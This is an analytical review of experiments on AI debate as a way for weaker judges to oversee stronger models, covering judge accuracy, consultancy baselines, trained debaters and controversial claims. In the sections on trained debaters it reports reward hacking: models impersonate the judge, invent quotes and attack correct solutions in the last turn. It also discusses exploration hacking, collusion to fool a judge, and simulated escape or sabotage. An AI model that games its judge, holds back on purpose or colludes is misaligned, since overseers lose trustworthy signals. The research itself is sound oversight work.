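The experiment could also have missed a modest benefit. The five text-only tasks with nothing hidden had 640 questions in total. If a judge is right about 70% of the time, the difference between two protocols has a standard error of roughly √(2 × 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 640), or 2.6 points, so the test would often miss a gain of less than 5 points. (Asking the same questions under both protocols makes it somewhat more sensitive than this.)

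Kenton and colleagues wrote that strong evidence for debate would be that it is "significantly stronger than the QA without article baseline," meaning direct answering, and even that it matches a judge who reads the hidden text. They added, "we see neither." That is a fair summary of the other tasks but too harsh about the hidden-text tasks, where debate beat direct answering for three of the four judges.

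This split would be expected if debate helps mainly by retrieval, whereas the central claim implies a benefit in both cases. Supporters of the claim can reply that the questions left little room for improvement. The researchers usually paired the correct answer with a randomly chosen wrong option rather than the most tempting one, and a judge may be able to reject a random option without a debate.

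### More tests with nothing hidden

Khan and colleagues had already obtained similar results. According to Kenton and colleagues, they reported in an appendix that debate did no better than direct answering on datasets without hidden text when the same model was both debater and judge. We learn least about supervision from this arrangement, because the judge is as capable as the debaters.

The experiment in which seven models debated 100 grade-school math problems produced much the same result. Each problem came with a correct answer and a wrong one, each with a worked solution, and the four judges ranged from the small Llama 2 7B to GPT-4o. Debate didn't consistently beat direct answering, and it beat consultancy only slightly.

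The pilots described in *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* aimed for a much wider gap in skill. Five people who couldn't program saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output was right. They could question the models and search the web. One function looks as if it converts a number to another base:

- It writes down the remainder when *x* is divided by the base.
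- It subtracts the base from *x*, where a correct conversion would divide.
- It repeats both steps until *x* is zero or less.

For *x* = 8 and base 3, a correct conversion gives 22, but this function goes through 8, 5 and 2, writes a remainder of 2 each time and returns 222. The wrong option was 22, which a dishonest debater could defend by describing what the function appears meant to do. The first pilot had two wrong verdicts after debates, both on this question.

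In both pilots, judges were right slightly more often in consultancy than in debate. The pilots had no direct-answering baseline, so the results can't show whether debate helped. One judge reported working through the computation alone, which suggests that the questions in the first pilot didn't require much skill.

The second pilot used harder questions and replaced GPT-4 Turbo with Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model. Claude refused to argue if the instructions implied that it would be misleading someone, and on easy questions it sometimes switched to the correct side. On hard questions, the honest side also made more mistakes. The postmortem therefore attributes the failure to the models' poor lying on easy questions and poor reasoning on hard ones.

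The 90% accuracy in consultancy in the second pilot is also much less impressive than it would be with an even split of honest and dishonest consultants. Judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 70% overall, 65.6% with honest consultants and 87.5% with dishonest ones, which is only possible if eight of the ten consultants were honest. A judge who believed every consultant would therefore have scored 80%.

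Results are still mixed with newer models. In 2026 Carro and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate questions about little-known technologies and asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. Among the judges with no special instructions, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4% (*p* = 0.044), while that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, which was not quite significant. GPT-4o and two Gemini models showed no significant change.

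Even when nobody hides a text, a stronger model usually knows more facts than its judge, so debaters can still help by supplying information on these questions, as well as on MMLU, TruthfulQA and GPQA. Logic puzzles and math problems are better tests of skill, because everything a judge needs is in the question.

### Why didn't the judges gain more?

Kenton and colleagues remained optimistic partly because they had tested debate only on models that were already trained, whereas debate is meant as a method of training. If the lack of training explains the weak results, debaters trained against a judge should improve its accuracy even when it has all the information they have. Choosing the best of several drafts, which approximates training with less compute, should also improve accuracy.

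Choosing among several drafts of a speech has had mixed results. Kenton and colleagues found no clear benefit from choosing among four. In February 2026 Elasky and Nakasako also used four drafts, on abstract visual puzzles with small GPT-5 models. Selection raised judges' accuracy in one form of debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy in consultancy fell from 78% to 75%. On coding tasks, selection slightly favored consultancy. But selecting speeches can't change the solutions that debaters defend, whereas training could. Kenton and colleagues have since trained debaters on math problems in front of a weaker judge, which is a more direct test.

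Their second reason was that models have little practice at judging debates. Developers mostly train models to answer questions, and choose training methods by how well the resulting models answer test questions. A model may therefore be much better at answering directly than at weighing two arguments. If so, practice should make models better judges, and people, who hear arguments all their lives, should gain more from debate than models do.

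Kenton and colleagues gave judges some practice by showing them up to six worked examples before the real question, but accuracy didn't improve significantly. This counts against the explanation, although six examples are a much weaker form of practice than further training. However, judges' bias toward answers in a particular position was stronger in debates than in other protocols, as one might expect if the task was unfamiliar.

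The comparison with people supports the explanation better. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, human judges improved from 41.3% to 57.6% after debates with nothing hidden, while most model judges didn't gain significantly. But the experiment gave about half of the people a false starting belief, so they had more room to improve than a model that began at 85%. The people were also learning unfamiliar facts, so their gain doesn't show that debate made up for weaker reasoning.

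A third explanation comes from Kenton and colleagues' own review of 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 judged wrongly. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error. The losing side had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use the point. In 6 of the 12 TruthfulQA debates, the dishonest side interpreted an ambiguous question in its favor. The honest side made obviously poor arguments in only 2.

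In the logic debates, the honest debater often refuted the lie, but the judge still picked the wrong answer. This suggests that the auxiliary hypothesis that failed was that judges can follow the arguments. Training debaters will fix this only if they learn to explain flaws in terms a weak judge can check. If they only learn to sound convincing, the judge may become less accurate.

When Kenton and colleagues told judges to write out their reasoning before deciding, accuracy usually fell or stayed about the same. The researchers suspected that weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the better reasoning in the debate. If so, a weak judge has to check an argument without replacing it with a worse one of its own.

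### Gains with some pairs of models

Elasky and Nakasako, the next group to try, let the participants choose their own answers to coding tasks and visual puzzles, and let judges endorse both answers or neither. In their first results, debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, tied in 4 and did better in 1. Judges generally did at least as well when they saw only the proposed answers as when they also saw speeches.

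The worst failures came when both debaters were wrong. On coding tasks with the GPT-5 models, judges gave the right verdict on 11% of these cases after a debate, compared with 62% after hearing two consultants who didn't interact. Elasky and Nakasako think a judge who sees two confident debaters answering each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

Three months later the same two researchers, now with Goyal, reported gains over open consultancy on three of five pairs of models. A June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), added three pairs on math and reported gains on five of the eight. The researchers had changed the protocol since February. One model now proposes a solution, and a critic stronger than the judge decides whether to agree with it. They also used different models and harder problems, and dropped several datasets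 because the answer keys were unreliable or the models already solved almost everything.

They score judges by macro-F1, which penalizes automatic agreement. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect," they calculate

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

and then average the two results. Precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of cases deserving that verdict that receive it. Suppose the proposer is right 60.8% of the time and the judge always agrees. The judge's accuracy is 60.8%. F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect," so macro-F1 is only 0.378.

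In the following table, the first model in each pair debates and the second judges. "Answer only" means the judge sees the proposed solution without speeches. Numbers such as 122B give a model's size in billions of parameters.

| Task and pair | Answer only | Open consultancy | Debate | Accuracy gain over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 | 10.8 points |
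| Logic, Claude Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 | 10.9 points |
| Code, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 | 7.6 points |
| Code, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 | 1.3 points (not significant) |
| Code, Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 | 0.6 points (not significant) |
| Math, Qwen3.5 122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 | 2.5 points |
| Math, gpt-oss 120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 5.0 points |
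| Math, Qwen3.5 35B / Qwen3 4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 | 1.5 points (not significant) |

The three successful pairs in the top half of the table gained 14 to 16 points of macro-F1 over consultancy. For the Qwen pair on code, the gain fell to about 7 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, because the judge then did better in consultancy. These gains are substantial even though the researchers hid no information from the judge.

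On math with gpt-oss, debate did not help the judge, which scored 0.746 after a debate and 0.750 from the answer alone. Debate beat consultancy there only because a consultant's explanations had lowered the judge's score. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge scored higher on math after a debate than after consultancy or from the answer alone.

A researcher who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections online. The first was that debate might score higher on macro-F1 just because it makes judges agree less often. Elasky and colleagues replied that, for the Qwen pair on code, a judge who guessed but agreed as often as the real one would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. That gap accounts for about 1 point of a 14-point difference. Accuracy also rose significantly with all five successful pairs, so the objection doesn't explain the result.

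The second objection was that a critic that is free to agree isn't taking part in adversarial debate, and that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader." Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debates aren't adversarial and said they want to test the adversarial version too. Their experiment tests whether a second opinion from a strong model helps a weaker one. It doesn't test the central claim that lies are harder to defend, because neither model has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

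With the Claude pair, the critic helped mainly by getting the judge to accept correct solutions, rather than by refuting wrong ones. The judge tended to reject correct solutions that it couldn't have produced itself. After reading the critic's opening statement, it accepted correct solutions 33 points more often and wrong ones 8.5 points more often.

The judges' improvement also didn't come simply from having more text. For the two Qwen pairs on code, the researchers added a second consultant that solved the problem independently. The larger judge didn't improve significantly, and the smaller one got worse.

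### A prediction or a fit to five cases?

Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern with two requirements. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees the answer alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the three successful pairs on logic and code, judges did some of their own checking in at least 91% of correct verdicts after full debates. With gpt-oss on code, the figure was 82% after consultancy but 31% after debate.

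The researchers found this condition by comparing the pairs after they had the results, so it accommodates the results rather than predicting them. There are only ten ways to arrange three successes among five pairs, so a measure unrelated to debate would have a 1 in 10 chance of ranking all three successes above both failures. The researchers also considered a second measure, how much better a model is at checking solutions than at producing them, but it didn't separate the successes from the failures. If the two measures are independent, the chance that at least one would separate them by luck is 19%.

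The first part of the condition is also nearly true by definition, so a sceptic about debate would expect it too. If a judge who is right 70% of the time alone simply copies a critic who is right 85% of the time, the judge's accuracy rises by 15 percentage points. Copying a critic who is right 70% of the time would not raise it.

The judges seem to have often copied the critic. In the successful pairs on logic and code, the judges' scores after reading the critic's statement were within 3 points of the critic's. For the Qwen pair on code, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Elasky and colleagues say the judges were probably "just rubber stamping" much of the time, despite instructions to check for themselves.

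This fits badly with the second part of the condition, which attributes judges' success to checking. Both could be true if judges check but seldom overrule the critic, or if they check less carefully before making a mistake. The published rates of checking cover only correct verdicts, so they can't resolve the conflict. A more impressive result would be a judge that outperformed both the critic and its own unaided verdicts, because copying the critic could not produce that.

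Changing the judge provides better evidence than comparing pairs, because everything else stays the same. The researchers took the finished transcripts of the code debates and replaced the 35B judge with the 122B model, which matched the debaters. Consultancy's score rose from 0.692 to 0.805 while debate's hardly changed, so debate's lead fell from 14 points to about 3. The lead shrank along with the critic's advantage over the judge, which supports the first, less surprising part of the condition.

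The three math pairings could have been a proper test of a forecast. Five successes among eight cases can be arranged in 56 ways, so a correct forecast would have been hard to make by luck. But Elasky and colleagues didn't present the new results as such a test. They say the level of ability a judge needs depends on the domain, which allows for gpt-oss failing on code and gaining on math. If that level can vary from task to task, it can be made to fit any result unless someone measures it first.

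The researchers recommend that anyone who wants to use debate first measure whether the critic beats the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. They could still turn this condition into a prediction by taking these measurements on new tasks, with critics and judges from different model families, and publishing which pairs should gain and by how much before running the debates. So far, every pair has come from a single family, so critic and judge may share blind spots.

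### As the gap grows

Better debaters make one part of the condition easier to meet but may make the other harder. A stronger critic has more to offer a fixed judge, but its arguments may be harder for that judge to check.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tried to estimate how oversight depends on this gap. The researchers had language models of varying ability play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent. In the debate game, modeled on Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the overseer is the judge. The researchers measured each model's general ability by its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two chatbots. With a gap of 400 points, people are expected to prefer the stronger model's answer about 91% of the time.

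On TruthfulQA, judges with higher general ratings were better at judging, but debaters with higher ratings were no better at winning. Two logic and story datasets gave similar results, while on BoolQ higher ratings didn't help either role much. The researchers found this promising because it suggests that a good judge may remain effective against very persuasive debaters.

They then calculated what would happen if people tried to cross a large gap in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which becomes the overseer of the next, and so on. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance is

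*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Adding steps makes each gap smaller, but each added step is another chance to fail. Three steps with a 90% chance of success each, for instance, all succeed only 73% of the time. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about finding a hidden killer), 10% for finding deliberate flaws in code and 9.4% for a simulated AI escape attempt. These chances were lower for stronger systems.

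Debate did best of the four games, but a judge who guesses between two answers already wins half of all single debates, and an overseer is less likely to win the other games by guessing. The rising scores of stronger judges are also ambiguous, because there is no baseline in which the judges answer without a debate. A more capable model already knows more of the answers to TruthfulQA, so its judging would improve even if the debates added nothing.

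## What happens when models are trained to win debates?

The 2018 theory is about trained debaters, and several research groups blamed disappointing results on using debaters that were prompted but not trained. A few experiments have tested this explanation by training models to win debates.

### A first attempt at Anthropic

*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training debaters based on Claude 2 to argue about *QuALITY* stories that the judge couldn't see. Each debater wrote one argument without seeing the other's, because Anthropic's models had struggled to respond to opponents in earlier attempts. A debater's reward was the judge's score for its own answer minus the score for the rival answer.

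Radhakrishnan also trained the judge, another version of Claude 2, on the correct answers. For comparison, Radhakrishnan trained a "blind" judge on the same questions without any arguments. The table shows the accuracy of both judges on 500 new questions.

| Training step | Judge reads the arguments | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

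The benefit of reading the arguments grew from about 6 points to about 11. Bowman presented this as a system getting better at finding the truth even as its dishonest debater became more effective. But the judge had been trained too, and with the judge held fixed, Radhakrishnan found no strong relationship between the debaters' strength and the judge's accuracy. Radhakrishnan had hoped for an upward trend and thought it was probably absent because the models available then were too limited. That explanation looks weaker now, because the next experiment found the trend with a small open model.

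### Self-play with a small model

In September 2024, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael of New York University published *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The paper tested a forecast Rein and Michael had helped write in 2023, that judges would become more accurate as debaters grew more skilled.

The debater was Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, first trained to imitate speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Before fine-tuning, it sided with consultants 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy for debate to beat. The judge was generally much more capable than the debaters and lacked only access to the *QuALITY* story, so the experiment tested only an information gap.

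Each debate had two turns. The debaters wrote opening speeches without seeing each other's, then replied. To find out which speeches worked, Arnesen and colleagues had the model debate itself:

1. They chose one of the two copies as the target.
2. The target wrote two versions of its opening speech, and the opponent wrote one.
3. For each opening, the target wrote two versions of its second speech, which made four complete transcripts.
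4. The judge read each transcript and gave a probability that the target's answer was correct.
5. Each second speech received the probability from its own transcript. Each opening speech received the average from the two transcripts that contained it.

This gave three pairs of competing speeches per debate. Repeating it for both sides of 1,252 questions produced 7,512 pairs in each of two rounds of training.

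The researchers trained the model on these pairs with a modified form of direct preference optimization, or DPO, a method that learns from comparisons between two outputs. Ordinary DPO uses only the information that one output was better. The modified form also uses how much better it was. Suppose (with invented scores) that two opening speeches earned 0.65 and 0.45. The researchers turned the difference into a target preference,

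*P* = σ(7 × (0.65 − 0.45)) = σ(1.4) ≈ 0.80,

where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)) converts any number into one between 0 and 1. They then calculated the model's current preference from how its probability of writing each speech had changed since the start of this training:

*P*<sub>model</sub> = σ(0.5 × [log(new ÷ old probability of the first speech) − log(new ÷ old probability of the second)]).

At the start nothing has changed, so *P*<sub>model</sub> is 0.5. Training reduces the quantity

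−*P* log *P*<sub>model</sub> − (1 − *P*) log(1 − *P*<sub>model</sub>),

which is lowest when the two preferences match. To reach 0.80, the expression in square brackets must rise to 2.8, so the odds of writing the first speech instead of the second must grow about 16-fold. If the speeches had scored 0.56 and 0.54, the odds would need to grow by only about a third. A small extra term encourages the model to write the better speech more often.

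The debater's only reward during training came from the judge's probabilities, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results. The trained debater was much more persuasive than its starting version, beating it 82.5% of the time, a lead of about 270 Elo points. Training also raised the judge's accuracy slightly, by 4 percentage points (*p* < 10⁻⁶).

That *p*-value is less impressive than it looks, because it doesn't show whether a second training run would produce the same gain. On the 433 test questions, 4 points is about 17 more correct verdicts. With one debate per question, if 17 verdicts changed and all of them improved, *p* would be about 1 in 65,000. The reported *p* is smaller, so the researchers must have used repeated debates or many versions of the debater.

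The judges were also more accurate than they would have been if they had simply accepted the debater's own choice of answer. Before DPO, the debater picked the correct answer 66% of the time when it could choose a side, while judges averaged 77% after debates. This is encouraging, but the judge was a stronger model than the debater, and nobody had trained the debater to answer questions.

### Two advisers who never meet

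Arnesen and colleagues added two baselines to find out where debate's advantage came from. Both use consultants trained in the ordinary way, with one adviser and one judge. The accuracy figures are averages over all stages of training.

| Protocol | What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One adviser's speeches | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | An adviser for each answer, on separate occasions, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
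| Double consultancy | Both advisers' speeches together | 75% |
| Debate | Two debaters who can reply to each other | 77% |

Most of the 9-point gap between consultancy and debate disappeared once the judge could read both sides together, leaving about 2 points for everything else, including the replies. The researchers also trained models for debates with only one turn, and judges were just as accurate without the replies. They found little evidence that refutation affected the judge's decisions.

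In a one-turn debate, neither debater sees the other's speech, so the format is identical to double consultancy when the models answer, and the models differ only in their training. At first, judges were equally accurate with both kinds of model. From halfway through training, every version of the debate model led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultancy model, and the difference was significant for all but the last consultancy version.

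A likely reason is that a consultant's reward depends on its speech alone, while a debater's depends on how its speech compares with a rival's. An unsupported assertion may convince a judge who has nothing to compare it with. In the two-turn experiment, the trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than its starting version. The trained consultant quoted 70% fewer, although this change was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech was repeated from its first. The debater's new habits also worked much more reliably than the consultant's on GPT-4o, a judge the debater had not trained against.

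This benefit comes from what training rewards, so prompting alone could not have revealed it. The debaters practiced defending wrong answers as often as correct ones, and accuracy still rose, which makes it less plausible that debate worked only because the models were bad at defending wrong answers. But a debater that quotes almost twice as much also gives the judge more of the story, so the retrieval explanation fits the result at least as well as the central claim does.

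The consultancy results went against the 2023 forecast that judges would become less accurate as consultants grew more skilled. Accuracy showed no trend in the two-turn version and rose with the consultant's skill in the one-turn version, though the latter relationship was too noisy to distinguish from chance (*p* > 0.15).

The judge's initial scepticism may explain why accuracy did not fall. Khan and colleagues' strongest consultants convinced their judge in about 90% of sessions, which limits accuracy to 60%. In the two-turn version of this experiment, the consultants' success rate rose from 36% to about 50%, which raises the maximum accuracy from 86% to 100%. The forecast about consultancy seems to depend on a judge who is already inclined to agree.

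### Training the judge or a student instead

In 2024, another team trained only the judges. GPT-4o debated difficult exam questions in front of two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. The judges could see the same text as the debaters, so the experiment tested a gap in ability, though GPT-4o may just have known more facts on many of the questions. The team fine-tuned one copy of each judge on debates paired with the correct answers, and another copy on the same questions without debates. Both judges were about 6 points more accurate with debates.

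GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning judged less accurately after reading debates than a fine-tuned copy did without reading them. This supports the suggestion that models do badly as judges partly because they lack practice. Arnesen and colleagues cite the experiment as preliminary evidence that debate can work outside reading comprehension. The fine-tuned judge was also more accurate when the debaters were stronger. But it had been trained on GPT-4o's debates, so it may have done worse with weaker debaters because their style was unfamiliar. The debaters were not trained to debate, so the experiment can't show what happens once models have practiced exploiting a judge.

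In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used debate to improve training labels. In weak-to-strong generalization, a weak model labels examples and a stronger model learns from those labels, in the hope that it will outperform the weak one. Two copies of the strong model, Qwen-14B, first debated each example for three turns. Four copies of the weak model, Qwen-7B, learned to label examples with the help of the debate transcripts. The strong model then trained on the average of their labels.

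| Dataset | Weak model | Strong model, ordinary weak labels | Strong model, labels made with debate | Strong model, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 90.0% | 91.5% | 92.6% | 93.4% |
| BoolQ (Wikipedia) | 86.0% | 88.0% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| CosmosQA (everyday stories) | 87.5% | 88.2% | 88.8% | 89.8% |
| AnthropicHH (human preferences) | 48.8% | 49.5% | 50.2% | 50.8% |

On SciQ, the weak model scored 90.0 and a strong model with correct labels scored 93.4. Using debate gave a score of 92.6, closing 76% of that gap, compared with 44% for ordinary weak labels. Replacing debate with consultancy gave results within 0.2 points of ordinary labels on every dataset.

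Debate produced small gains of 0.6 to 1.1 points, and some of the improvement came from averaging four weak models. The 70% that Lang and colleagues report for AnthropicHH means very little, because the examples were balanced and even a model with correct labels scored barely above 50%. Nobody hid a text from the weak model, but the gap in ability was narrow. The debaters also received no reward for winning, so the study doesn't test the theory's claims about trained debaters.

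### Training debaters with nothing hidden

In 2026 two groups finally trained debaters on problems the judge could see in full. Both used competition mathematics and let the first debater choose its own answer. Both also trained a model to convince the judge with no opponent, which amounts to the trained form of open consultancy that Fabien Roger had asked for. (Roger's forecasts were about stories and science questions, so the results don't settle them.)

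Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, trained one Qwen3 model both to propose solutions and to criticize them, with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B as judge. They expected training with rewards from an answer key to produce the best solutions, training a proposer with no critic to produce the worst, and debate to fall in between. The results came out in that order, but they ran each method only once and had put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the baseline. With a much stronger judge, the methods no longer differed clearly.

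The critic learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer format, it agreed that the solution looked right, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. The proposer's solutions kept improving anyway, perhaps because the judge was still more likely to accept better ones.

Kenton and colleagues published a larger study in August 2026. Their debater was in the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The debater started slightly below that but soon overtook it.

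| Source of Alice's reward | Highest accuracy of Alice's answers | With further training |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads Alice's solution | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge also reads Bob's criticism | 74.7% | Holds steady |
| Answer key | 77.3% | Levels off |

Debate raised peak accuracy by only 2.1 points, or 45% of the gap between the baseline and the answer key. Its accuracy also didn't decline during training, whereas the lone Alice learned reward hacking, earning reward by exploiting the scorer's mistakes. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the lone Alice's solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or Bob. Developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training, so avoiding a decline matters more to them than a slightly higher peak.

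The comparison isn't perfectly even because the researchers cut debate's learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could itself delay reward hacking, though it less easily explains the higher peak. The researchers did three baseline runs, four debate runs and one run with the answer key. They estimated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledge that this is too high because the calculation treats several answers to one question as independent.

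Under debate, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely correlated with the truth as they had been at the start, while without it they became steadily worse. The 2023 forecast would suggest that debate makes the judge more accurate as the debaters improve, but that didn't happen.

A second experiment gave the 2018 theory better support. The researchers expected extra rounds to matter more to a weaker judge, so they turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its responses to fewer than 50 words. This judge did better with Bob's criticism than without it, and better still when Alice could reply, whereas the reply had made no difference with the ordinary judge. This is some of the first evidence from trained debaters that extra rounds help when a judge needs them. However, the debaters argued poorly. Bob invented quotes, and Alice responded with capital letters and accusations.

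### Does the critic have to be honest?

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew very long and won almost every debate, and the accuracy of Alice's answers collapsed. Kenton and colleagues solved this by limiting Bob to 150 words. They think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge unless researchers restrict the players. They therefore arrived at the successful design only after an earlier one had failed. The word limit may also stop Bob from explaining a subtle error.

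In 2018, Irving and colleagues hoped that both debaters would be honest at equilibrium. In a post about the DeepMind study, Kenton and colleagues instead accept that Bob may lie. They compare Bob to a defense attorney, who should argue as strongly as possible whatever the facts. They care only about Alice's first answer, because developers discard the rest of the debate after training. This is a reasonable engineering goal, but a weaker claim than the one from 2018. Telling Bob to be an "Honest Broker" made no difference, because the reward for winning overrode the instruction.

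Bob's lies don't seem to come from ignorance. When the researchers used the answer key to reward Bob for classifying solutions correctly, it learned to do this well. When they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) imitated training by generating many solutions and criticisms and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. Adding a critic generally improved the selected solutions, but selecting the strongest criticisms had no measurable further effect. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, so they could have missed a small benefit. However, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic did no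 better than no critic. If Arcadia's result holds in real training, the contest between two improving players that is central to the 2018 proposal may be unnecessary.

### What would training still have to show?

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use for a given purpose. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues sketched one for an AI research agent that might sabotage its company's work. They assumed that developers would train the agent by debate, and listed what the developers would have to show. They did not think anyone could yet make the argument convincingly.

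| What developers would have to show | Tests so far |
|---|---|
| Training has converged, so that neither debater is still improving | Partly tested by Kenton and colleagues |
| The debaters haven't avoided strategies that would earn more reward | Not tested |
| The judge makes no systematic errors that debaters can exploit | Tested in both math studies, which found such errors |
| A dishonest debater can't win with a flaw that nobody can locate | Not tested in training |
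| Small errors in the judgments don't change the final answer | Not tested |

Two debaters can improve at the same pace while the win rate stays steady, so Kenton and colleagues tested for convergence by pairing each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice stopped clearly improving about 40% of the way through training and Bob after about 25%, and neither appeared to be cycling through old strategies. But this was in the game with word limits, and two debaters can settle into stable play that is far from the best possible.

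The second requirement concerns exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep it hidden from people. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to rule this out, but they suggest several checks. One is to keep training one debater, Bob, while the other, Alice, stays fixed, and see whether Alice's reward falls.

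The closest existing experiment is a much easier test. Kenton and colleagues instructed Alice to give wrong answers, but training made Alice about as accurate as usual. They call this test relatively mild. A model that starts with a bad instruction but still tries whatever earns reward is different from one that holds back on purpose. They add in their post that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that already misaligned models could collude to fool the judge.

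Buhl and colleagues expect a judge's random errors to average out during training, so the danger is consistent errors, such as favoring long or emphatic criticism. They want evidence that people judge debates well enough and that the model standing in for people judges as they would. Every study here that trained debaters used a model as the judge, and only Arnesen and colleagues trained that model on human verdicts. Carro and colleagues found that debate helps people more reliably than it helps weaker models, so human and model judges may not be interchangeable.

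The sketch relies on prover-estimator debate to handle flaws that nobody can locate, and it calls for a mathematical proof that the protocol works. None of these training experiments used that protocol. Their problems also had short, checkable answers, which give a dishonest debater less opportunity to build an argument too large for anyone to search.

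## Can debate correct judges who start with a false belief?

In 2018 Irving and colleagues asked whether one debater could ever win if the other opened with a falsehood that the judge already believed. They suggested choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers are biased, then checking whether the bias changes as a debate grows from one step to two or three. The experiments with *QuALITY* couldn't test this, because the judges hadn't read the stories and so had no existing beliefs about their plots. In 2025 another team tried subjects on which many people had already made up their minds.

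### Arguing about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) collected factual claims about COVID-19 that people's existing views might lead them to accept or reject. Examples include the claims that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks and that people without symptoms play only a minor role in spreading the virus. The researchers used GPT-4o to help screen out claims that were vague, outdated or easy to judge from the wording alone.

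They surveyed 650 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that recruits research participants, and kept 68 who gave clear and consistent answers. Half held mainstream scientific views, and the other half, the sceptics, believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. GPT-4o then matched claims to the survey questions so that judges would see claims related to their beliefs.

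The judge began each session by calling a claim true or false and giving a confidence from 0 to 100. In consultancy, GPT-4o argued for an assigned verdict over three rounds and answered the judge's comments. In debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite verdicts in opening arguments, rebuttals and closing statements. At the end of each session, the judge assessed the claim again.

The AI advisers could cite web pages from a pool that included both reliable sources and misinformation, so a dishonest debater could accurately cite a false page. In this respect the test was harder than the *QuALITY* experiments, where a program verified the quotes and the story itself was never wrong.

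### Who gained, and compared with what?

Judges were right after 70.1% of the debates about COVID-19 and about 60% of the consultancies. The following table gives the leads in percentage points, with rough intervals calculated from the number of sessions. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because each judge took part in several sessions.

| Judges | Consultancies | Debates | Debate's lead | Approximate 95% interval |
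|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 227 | 232 | 15.2 | 6 to 24 |
| Sceptical | 221 | 216 | 4.7 | −4 to 14 |
| All | 448 | 448 | 10 | 4 to 16 |

Sceptics' accuracy was 4.7 points higher after debate than after consultancy, but the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.2). The abstract also misleadingly describes this difference as sceptics who "initially misjudge claims" moving toward accurate views, although the difference doesn't measure how many sceptics changed their minds.

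To test whether the two groups really responded differently, the researchers fitted a model in which the log odds of a correct verdict were

β₀ + β₁ × belief + β₂ × protocol + β₃ × belief × protocol + β₄ × experience with AI + *u*,

where *u* allows for some people being better judges than others. The term β₃ measures how much debate's advantage depends on the judge's beliefs. The estimate was an odds ratio of 1.55, meaning that debate multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by about one and a half times as much for mainstream judges as for sceptics. But the 95% interval ran from 0.87 to 2.74 (*p* = 0.13), so the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

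The larger gain among mainstream judges also seems to come from their poor results in consultancy. The two groups were almost equally accurate after debates, but subtracting the leads in the table puts mainstream judges at roughly 55% after consultancy and sceptics at roughly 65%. Sceptics may have been slower to believe a lone adviser who was wrong, though the experiment can't confirm this.

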